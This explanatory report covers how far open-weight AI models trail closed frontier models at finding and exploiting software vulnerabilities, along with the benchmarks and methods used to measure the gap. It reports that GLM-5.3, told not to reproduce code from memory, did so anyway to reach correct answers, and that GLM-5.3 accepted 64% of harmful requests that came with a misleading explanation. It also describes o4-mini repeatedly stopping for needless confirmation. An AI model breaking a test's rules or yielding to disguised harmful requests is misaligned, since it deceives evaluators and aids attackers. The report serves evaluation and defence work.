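# How far open-weight AI models lag behind the frontier in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

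## Open-weight and closed models, and why the gap is counted in months

Large AI models can read and write computer code, which also lets them find security flaws in software and, increasingly, turn those flaws into working attacks. A closed model runs on machines that its developer or the developer's partners control, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, which are the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. The models best at hacking have so far been closed, and the lag is the time open-weight models have taken to reach the same level.

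Since 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking skill of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability available at a given date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's first public analysis of the question, puts the lag of two open-weight models from the spring and early summer of 2026 at four to seven months.

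### Flaws, fixes and the four stages of an attack

Suppose a company sells a padlock with a design mistake that lets it spring open when someone taps it in the right place. The mistake is the vulnerability. The exploit is the tap, once someone has worked out exactly where and how hard to hit the lock. If the company redesigns the spring and sends the new part to every owner, that part is the patch.

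A zero-day is a flaw with no fix available, so even a careful defender has nothing to install. Once the developers release a patch, the flaw becomes an n-day. It still endangers everyone who hasn't installed the patch, and attackers can learn from the accompanying notice which software to target. Some writers use "zero-day" more narrowly, for a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. The broader definition suits defenders better, because a known but unfixed flaw leaves them just as exposed.

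An attack on software runs through four stages:

- Vulnerability discovery is finding the flaw: somebody notices that the lock can open without its key.
- Triage is deciding which reported flaws are real, reachable and serious. A padlock that springs open only with its back plate off, on a workbench, is a curiosity.
- Exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working attack, which for the padlock means a tap that succeeds every time.
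- Intrusion is using exploits and other means to move through a network to a goal. The shed holds a ladder, and the ladder reaches an upstairs window.

Intrusion is usually the longest of these. Crossing one of AISI's simulated company networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Attackers and defenders need different parts of this list. An attacker working with an n-day can skip discovery, because the published fix reveals the flaw. A defender has to discover and triage flaws, like an attacker looking for new ones, and then write a patch and get people to install it. Installation is slow. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reviewed the events of April to July 2026 and concluded that defenders were held back by checking reports, maintainers' capacity, and how quickly organisations could apply patches, and no longer by discovery.

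### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a closed model handles every request, so it can run classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous requests), ban a customer, tighten a safeguard after somebody gets round it, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that these measures all depend on control over access, and that a developer who publishes the weights loses them permanently. People can copy the files, share them and run them on machines that outsiders cannot observe. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily.

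A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, announced that from 14 September 2026 its service would send every request for its V4-Pro model to the newer V4.1-Flash, for reasons of performance and cost rather than safety. Customers of the service lost access to V4-Pro that day, but anyone who had downloaded its open weights kept the model.

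Licences do only a little to prevent misuse. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published its GLM-5.2 model under the permissive MIT licence. For the next version, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, it required a safety review from any provider with revenue above $10 billion. Such a clause may restrain a large cloud company, which has assets to lose, but it will not stop a criminal.

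The remaining option is to change the model before release. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, removed hacking-related material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying that it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Nobody independent has verified the figures. On this evidence, filtering reduces hacking skill but leaves most of it in place, perhaps because so much of hacking is general coding ability.

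Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* notes that this is too large for practically any single consumer machine. Running the model requires owning or renting much more powerful hardware, which rules out a teenager with a laptop, but probably not an organised criminal group and certainly not a state.

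Open weights also help defenders. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a task, and keep using it without anyone changing or withdrawing it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, suffered a break-in and asked commercial frontier models to help investigate. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. According to Aspen Digital, Hugging Face had to use the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure instead.

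### Project Glasswing and the value of a delay

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

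The scheme depends on giving selected defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a capability that attackers cannot yet use. "It will not be long before such capabilities proliferate," Anthropic wrote, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely." Restricting a model only gives defenders time to repair software, and that time ends when another developer reaches the same capability and shares it less carefully. That could be a rival closed developer; AISI counts both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, among the largest jumps it has recorded. It could also be an open-weight developer, and once the weights are released, nobody can restore the restriction.

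Defenders plan around the gap between closed and open-weight models, which AISI calls "preparation time". A bank with access to Mythos Preview had to decide which systems to scan first, and the answer depends on whether it has three months or twelve before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic expected that defence might take years, but that AI capabilities would advance substantially within "the next few months". According to Aspen Digital, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told company boards on 22 June to act in months rather than years.

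The head start and the lag can still differ, because defenders do not all begin at once. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had roughly 50 initial partners and extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so the later group lost two months. A hospital outside the programme had no head start of its own, only whatever patches the partners' work produced.

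Selective access has since become normal practice. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, which aims to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale" (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). Anthropic previously withheld a whole model and now withholds one version of it. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 largely for verified organisations. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on hacking and biology.

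### Z.ai's two weeks, and the releases after it

On 14 August 2026 the open-weight developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 without releasing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai set up a tiered programme for selected security partners. It also conceded that once the weights were public it could not control how people modified or used them.

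Customers could use GLM-5.3 from launch, by subscription or through Z.ai's API, which lets other programs call the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. The two-week delay in releasing the weights therefore postponed unmonitored use and gave the partners time to test. It did not give them a head start like Glasswing's, in which the public has no access at all. Z.ai released the weights as promised, around 28 August, according to Xataka.

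People in the field disagreed about how much this mattered. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skill near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, so the warning deserves some caution, though it may still be right. The DeepLearning.AI article contrasts it with a July test by the British and American government institutes, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. But this reassuring result comes from a model that GLM-5.3 had already overtaken at developing exploits. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures that skill, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

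GLM-5.3 did not keep the open-weight lead for long either. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 24 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, against 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to scores reproduced by IT之家. Which model is strongest depends on the test, though. On Moonshot's internal exploit benchmark, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7, above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81.0.

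Later in November Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 and said it would release the weights after it finished hardening the model for safety, but according to Xataka it set no date. Alibaba, which has published many open-weight models, released Qwen4-Max as a closed model on 16 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore remained the leading open-weight release on ExploitBench at the end of the month.

### The models and their dates

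The table lists the models that recur in measurements of the lag. Most of the dates come from sources already named. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that GLM-5.2's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 16 June. DeepSeek (2026) states that it put the V4 series on its service and published the weights at the same time, and AISI's intervals place V4-Pro in April. GPT-6 Astra's date is from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which describes the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

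| Model | Developer | First available | Weights public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | No | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | No | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026, selected defenders only | No | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | No | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | April 2026 | AISI, DeepSeek |
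| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026; US export restrictions from 12 to 30 June | No | Aspen Digital |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Late June 2026, controlled release at first | No | Aspen Digital |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Mid-July 2026 | End of July 2026 (announced date) | Aspen Digital, AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | About 28 August 2026 | Axios, Xataka |
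| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026, limited set of organisations first | No | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 24 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | IT之家, TechNode |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | No | TecAdmin |

The lag is counted in months partly because a model's release date is ambiguous. About two weeks separated the start of sales from the release of the weights for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and partners may use a closed model for weeks before the public hears of it. A two-week difference changes a four-month lag by about an eighth, so anyone quoting a lag should say which date they used. For an attacker who wants no monitoring or safeguards, the relevant date is when the weights are released.

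The lag is counted in months because years would be too coarse a unit for the eight closed models in the table, which all appeared within about twelve months. The table alone does not show the lag. GLM-5.2's weights came out ten weeks after Mythos Preview, but AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to Opus 4.5 on long ones, so ten weeks is not its lag behind any model. Measuring the lag requires a test of hacking skill that can show which closed model an open-weight model has matched.

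## Choosing tests of hacking skill

Evaluators mostly use four kinds of test, and each covers a different part of an attack. A model may trail by a few months on one and by much longer on another, so the measured lag depends partly on the choice of test.

### What the model has to do, and how evaluators score it

In a capture-the-flag task, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately weak system, and contestants prove that they broke in by producing it. *Cybench* (2024), from Stanford University, draws 40 such professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. Many of the tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so *Cybench* also splits each one into subtasks to measure how far a model gets before it fails. Capture-the-flag tasks test single skills in isolation, but according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*,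 a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines.

A second kind of test uses real bugs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by a Google service that feeds programs random inputs until something breaks. The model gets a short description of one flaw and the program's source code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it succeeds only if that input crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

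Making a program crash is still far from carrying out an attack. The standard version of CyberGym also doesn't test vulnerability discovery, because the model gets a description of the flaw that usually indicates roughly where to look. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* nonetheless presents it as a test of discovery. When Wang and colleagues removed the description, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from about 9% to 3.5%. A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), is closer to a defender's job. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects, and the model has to find each flaw, demonstrate it with an input that triggers it and write the patch.

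CyberGym stops short of exploit development, which *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests using 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript code in Google's Chrome browser and several others. Google has hardened V8 heavily and pays $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for one of these flaws. The model receives the published fix, so this is an n-day test. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action.

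Lee and Brumley grade 16 capabilities in five tiers rather than as a single pass or fail. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside V8's protected area, breaking out of that area, and taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice. Automatic checks use fresh random values each time, so a model cannot pass by just claiming success, and a capability counts only if it works in all three rounds. The headline figure combines the best results of three attempts, so it measures what a model can do rather than how reliably it does it.

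*ExploitGym* (2026) is an alternative with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Evaluators can switch individual defences on and off. Lee and Brumley note that some models fitted in about eight times as many turns as others within the two-hour time limit, so a model could look weak only because its service is slow.

For intrusion, evaluators use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step, 20-hour company network from the previous section. It has about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected internal database and steal the data. AISI gives each run a budget of 100 million tokens, which limits how much text the model may read and write. It usually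 averages the steps completed over ten runs, and it also counts the runs that reach the end. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the range more coarsely, grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones.

Range scores are hard to interpret because when a model stalls, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also has far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats lags measured on ranges as weaker evidence.

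### Saturation, and the opposite problem

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If a closed model scores 100% in April and an open-weight model scores 100% in September, the open-weight model's lag behind the April model is at least five months and could be much longer. The closed model may have been able to solve harder problems, while the open-weight model may have only just managed the ones on the test.

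AISI's shorter tasks show how quickly a test can become too easy to separate the strongest models. No model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. By May 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Cybench is older, has only 40 tasks and uses the same sort of competition problem, so it probably can't separate models this strong either.

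AISI limits each attempt on its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, it finds success rates so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Recent models gain most from larger budgets, so the limit can understate their advantage. AISI checked for this when it compared open-weight with closed models, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models at 50 million tokens per task.

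CyberGym also no longer separates the top models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Z.ai ran all 1,507 flaws, a score near 84% has a margin of error of almost two points either way, so the three are level. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far below Mythos 5's 78.0%, so the CyberGym scores alone don't show that the lag has vanished.

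ExploitBench is also becoming too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100, so the test cannot show how far an open-weight model trails Astra, though it can still rank that model among the closed models of spring and summer 2026.

A tie between two closed models can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview across a range of hacking benchmarks. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on none. GPT-5.5 managed one when Lee and Brumley gave it OpenAI's own harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work.

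A test can also be too hard to separate models. If Lee and Brumley had counted only complete exploits, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 would have tied at zero. They also counted lower tiers of success, and Opus 4.7 gained at least limited control inside V8 on 12 flaws, compared with three for GLM 5.1.

### Memory of public code, and Irregular's test of GLM-5.3

Developers train their models on public code, including the open-source projects where testers find the flaws they use, so a model may recall an answer that it was supposed to work out. In October 2026 the AI security company Irregular published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 that shows how large this effect can be, though press coverage sometimes confused two separate findings.

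In the first part of the evaluation, which tested intrusion, Irregular ran GLM-5.3's officially released weights on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, its own set of multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once each, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services and then coordinated work across several machines. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 had completed no scenarios and often got through the early stages but then lost track of the attack. Kimi K3 had completed one in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

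Closed models did far better than the open-weight model, which completed three of 13 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical. The gap is clear, but nobody can convert it into months of lag without knowing which scenarios the models shared.

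In the second part, which tested bug finding, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. Reviewers, with help from an AI agent, then read records of successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered version to find the flaw, and the instructions did not forbid this.

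The 80% figure covers only the successful runs that the reviewers examined, and it does not apply to the three network scenarios. Memory did not decide all of the examined runs. In some it gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Still, the figure means that the test measured familiarity with the code as well as skill. Cutting off the internet would not have helped, because the code is stored in the model's weights.

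In separate tests of whether GLM-5.3 followed instructions, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by going around a rule that the test depends on. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* distinguishes this from the bug-finding runs, in which the model broke no rule.

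Irregular had seen closed models recall code too, so the effect on the measured lag depends on whether open-weight or closed models do this more. The evaluation does not show which do. If open-weight models rely more on recall, bug-finding tests on public code make the lag look shorter than it is.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in CyberGym by comparing each model's success on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference for any of four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but the later groups held only 88 to 142 flaws, too few to reveal a modest effect. Repeating the check on current models would not be useful, because CyberGym's newest flaw dates from April 2025 and the training data of models released in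 2026 probably includes all of its flaws.

Private tests avoid much of this. In *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a group of security testers describe ten scenarios built from flaws they found themselves, including one at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the set. But outsiders cannot check a private test, and ten scenarios is a small sample.

### Refusals

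A model that declines a task scores zero on it, as if it lacked the skill. This distorts the measured lag because users can remove the safeguards only from an open-weight model, as the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. If evaluators leave a closed model's filters on, the model looks weaker than it is and the lag looks shorter.

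The July test of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes avoided this because the closed models had their safeguards off. Refusals by open-weight models cause less trouble. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's tasks, AISI asked again. Refusals also depend on how a request is worded. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's scenarios, but Realtid reports that in Anthropic's September tests it refused openly harmful requests and accepted 64% of those that came with a misleading explanation.

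Excessive caution can also lower a model's score, even without a safety filter. OpenAI's o4-mini reproduced fewer than 3% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. Lee and Brumley search the records of every ExploitBench run for standard refusals, which is an easy precaution for any evaluator.

### Networks where nobody fights back

AISI's ranges have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Mythos Preview's success on "The Last Ones" therefore shows that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and AISI draws no stronger conclusion. AISI expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the best models, and plans new ranges with monitoring and live incident response.

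Some evaluators have started to add defences to their tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes protective software on the target machines. Models sometimes got past it, but their results varied widely from run to run and they left signs that a defender could notice. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* lists a separate set of tasks on avoiding detection.

Cyber ranges without defenders may understate the lag. Open-weight models have so far been weakest at long chains of dependent steps, and an alert defender makes every chain longer and leaves less room for error. This remains a guess until somebody runs open-weight and frontier models on the same defended range.

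### A checklist for picking a test

- Both models should score well clear of 0% and 100%. If the closed model is at the ceiling, give the lag as a minimum.
- The test needs scores for older closed models, from at least the past year. Without them an evaluator gets a gap in points and no way to date it.
- Match the test to the worry. ExploitBench suits someone who fears attacks on unpatched software, and a cyber range suits someone who fears a break-in spreading through a company.
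- Count the tasks. With 41 pass-or-fail tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, against 2.5 points with 1,507. CAISI gave its estimate for Kimi K3 a wider range than its other estimates because it rested on ExploitBench alone.
- Find out whether the answers were public before the developers trained the models. If they were, look for a review of the transcripts like Irregular's.
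- Confirm that the evaluators switched off the closed model's safeguards and checked for refusals.
- Every model should face the same tasks with the same budget, preferably in turns or tokens rather than hours, and a comparable harness.
- Check whether the target had defences, and don't apply a lag from an undefended network to a bank.

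## Converting scores into months

Evaluators use four methods to convert a gap in points into a gap in months. All four rely on the release dates of older closed models.

### Matching an older closed model

AISI uses the simplest method. It runs the open-weight model and a series of closed models on the same tasks with the same limits, finds the earliest closed model that did as well, and subtracts that model's release date from the open-weight model's.

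AISI used 70 of the 96 short tasks in its suite so that it could compare current models with older ones, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so it lagged by four months. The models performed similarly at all four difficulty levels, from tasks suited to a data analyst to tasks for a specialist with ten years' experience, which makes it less likely that the overall match was due to chance.

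The method works well only if closed models come out often enough to provide a close match. Suppose the best closed model scores 40% in November, a new one scores 60% in February, and an open-weight model scores 50% in June. The first closed model to score at least 50% is February's, so the lag is four months. But a straight line between the two closed scores passes 50% around New Year, which makes the lag five and a half months. The shorter figure is better for showing when anyone could first use a closed model this good, while the longer one is better for following a trend because it depends less on release dates.

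Sometimes no closed model's score matches the open model's, and the comparison gives only a minimum lag. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on that range was therefore more than seven months.

### Measuring the distance between two trend lines

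CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. Item response theory starts from a grid of which students answered which questions correctly, and estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

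CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings (Elo), where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model 200 points stronger has a 76% chance (odds of about 3 to 1), and one 400 points stronger has a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1).

To convert scores into months, CAISI plots ability against release date. It fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, starting from the release of OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning. A model counts as frontier only if it beat every earlier model from its own country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which equals the gap in points divided by the points the American line gains each month.

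CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro provides ratings to try this on, although they cover five subjects, including mathematics and software engineering, not just hacking. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4-Pro, from the same month, at 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI found V4-Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months older, so the American frontier had gained roughly 58 points a month over those eight months.

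The method can rate a model that took only some of the tests, so *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) could rate Kimi K3 from ExploitBench alone.

It also makes two strong assumptions. One is that a single number can describe a model's hacking skill. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%), and a single rating averages over that difference. The other is that progress follows a straight line on this scale. A sudden jump like the one in April 2026 violates that assumption.

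Another problem with the definition is that CAISI's lines compare countries rather than licences. This makes little difference while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but a closed Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max could raise the Chinese line even though its weights are not public.

### Combining many tests into one index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Its hacking version, the Cyber ECI, draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. They include AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

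Epoch AI mostly collects published scores and corrects them for tests on which nobody could score 100%. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow the full attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 62%. Epoch AI combines the corrected scores into one index and plots it against release dates. The lag is how long ago the closed frontier was at the open-weight model's level. Using this method, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

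An index is less affected by saturation than any single test, because harder benchmarks still separate the models after the easy ones stop. But the evidence behind it is uneven. Some scores come from developers' reports on their own models, using private tests, so few models have results on every test. The index also depends on which tests Epoch AI includes. Most of the fifteen reward exploit development, so the Cyber ECI measures little of a model's ability to discover vulnerabilities.

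### Comparing time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, evaluators run the model on tasks of known length and fit a curve that shows its success rate falling as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If horizons double every D months, then

lag = D × log2 (closed horizon ÷ open-weight horizon)

Lyptus Research did this with 291 hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019, and that open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months. That lag is about one doubling period, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could.

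AISI has repeatedly revised its estimate of the doubling time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the November 2025 estimate of roughly eight months. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "significantly outperformed this trend", according to the AISI post quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI does not know whether those two models are a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. Its chart, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces, shows very wide uncertainty ranges for both models because they had saturated the tasks.

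Horizons are easy to understand, but they rely on the assumption that tasks which take humans longer are also harder for models. They also depend heavily on the token budget. When Lyptus Research raised the budget from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Testing two models with different budgets could therefore create a false lag or hide a real one.

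### The lag jumps

The leading open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day its weights are released. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on release day, and its lag then grew by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrived. The table uses AISI's matches on short tasks and assumes that no other open-weight model took the lead between the releases of the two that AISI tested.

| Date in 2026 | Leading open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
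|---|---|---|---|
| April, release of V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 months |
| 15 June | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| 16 June, release of GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| 26 July, the day before Kimi K3's weights were due | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | More than 5 months |

This explains why some estimates seem to disagree when both can be right for their dates. On 4 June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open-weight models were perhaps five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Less than two weeks later, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks.

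The lag measured on the day a leading open-weight model is released is also shorter than the typical lag, because the lag grows until the next one replaces it. If each new leader starts four months behind the frontier and is replaced after two months, the lag averages five months. Adding about half the time between these releases therefore gives an estimate of the typical lag.

New closed models don't change this kind of lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the general index. That release widened the gap in skill, but it didn't change how many months the leading open-weight model was behind the closed model it had matched.

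### Looking back and looking forward

The lags given so far show how long ago closed frontier models were as capable as open-weight models are now. A hospital deciding how quickly to replace old software instead needs an estimate of when open-weight models will match today's frontier.

If both sides improve at steady rates, the lag in months depends on which side's rate is used to divide the score gap. Suppose closed models lead by 300 points and gain 60 a month, while open-weight models gain 50. The best closed models were at the current open-weight level five months ago (300 ÷ 60), but open-weight models will need six months to reach today's frontier (300 ÷ 50). The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

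A forward lag can't be measured until an open-weight model matches the frontier model. Mythos Preview may be a completed case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) says that models with similar skill at exploits "have now arrived", and names GLM-5.3. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and GLM-5.3's weights were released around 28 August, 4.7 months later.

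The Cyber ECI points to a different answer. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two estimates differ mostly because they define a match differently. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, stress that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. Barry's comparison requires an equal score across many tests. The first standard is more useful for assessing a particular kind of attack, and the second for comparing overall progress.

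At the end of November 2026, no open-weight model had matched GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench, so GPT-6 Astra's forward lag was at least twelve weeks. Leaving cases with no final figure out of an average would make the forward lag look too short, because the levels that open-weight models are slowest to match would be missing. AISI likewise warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

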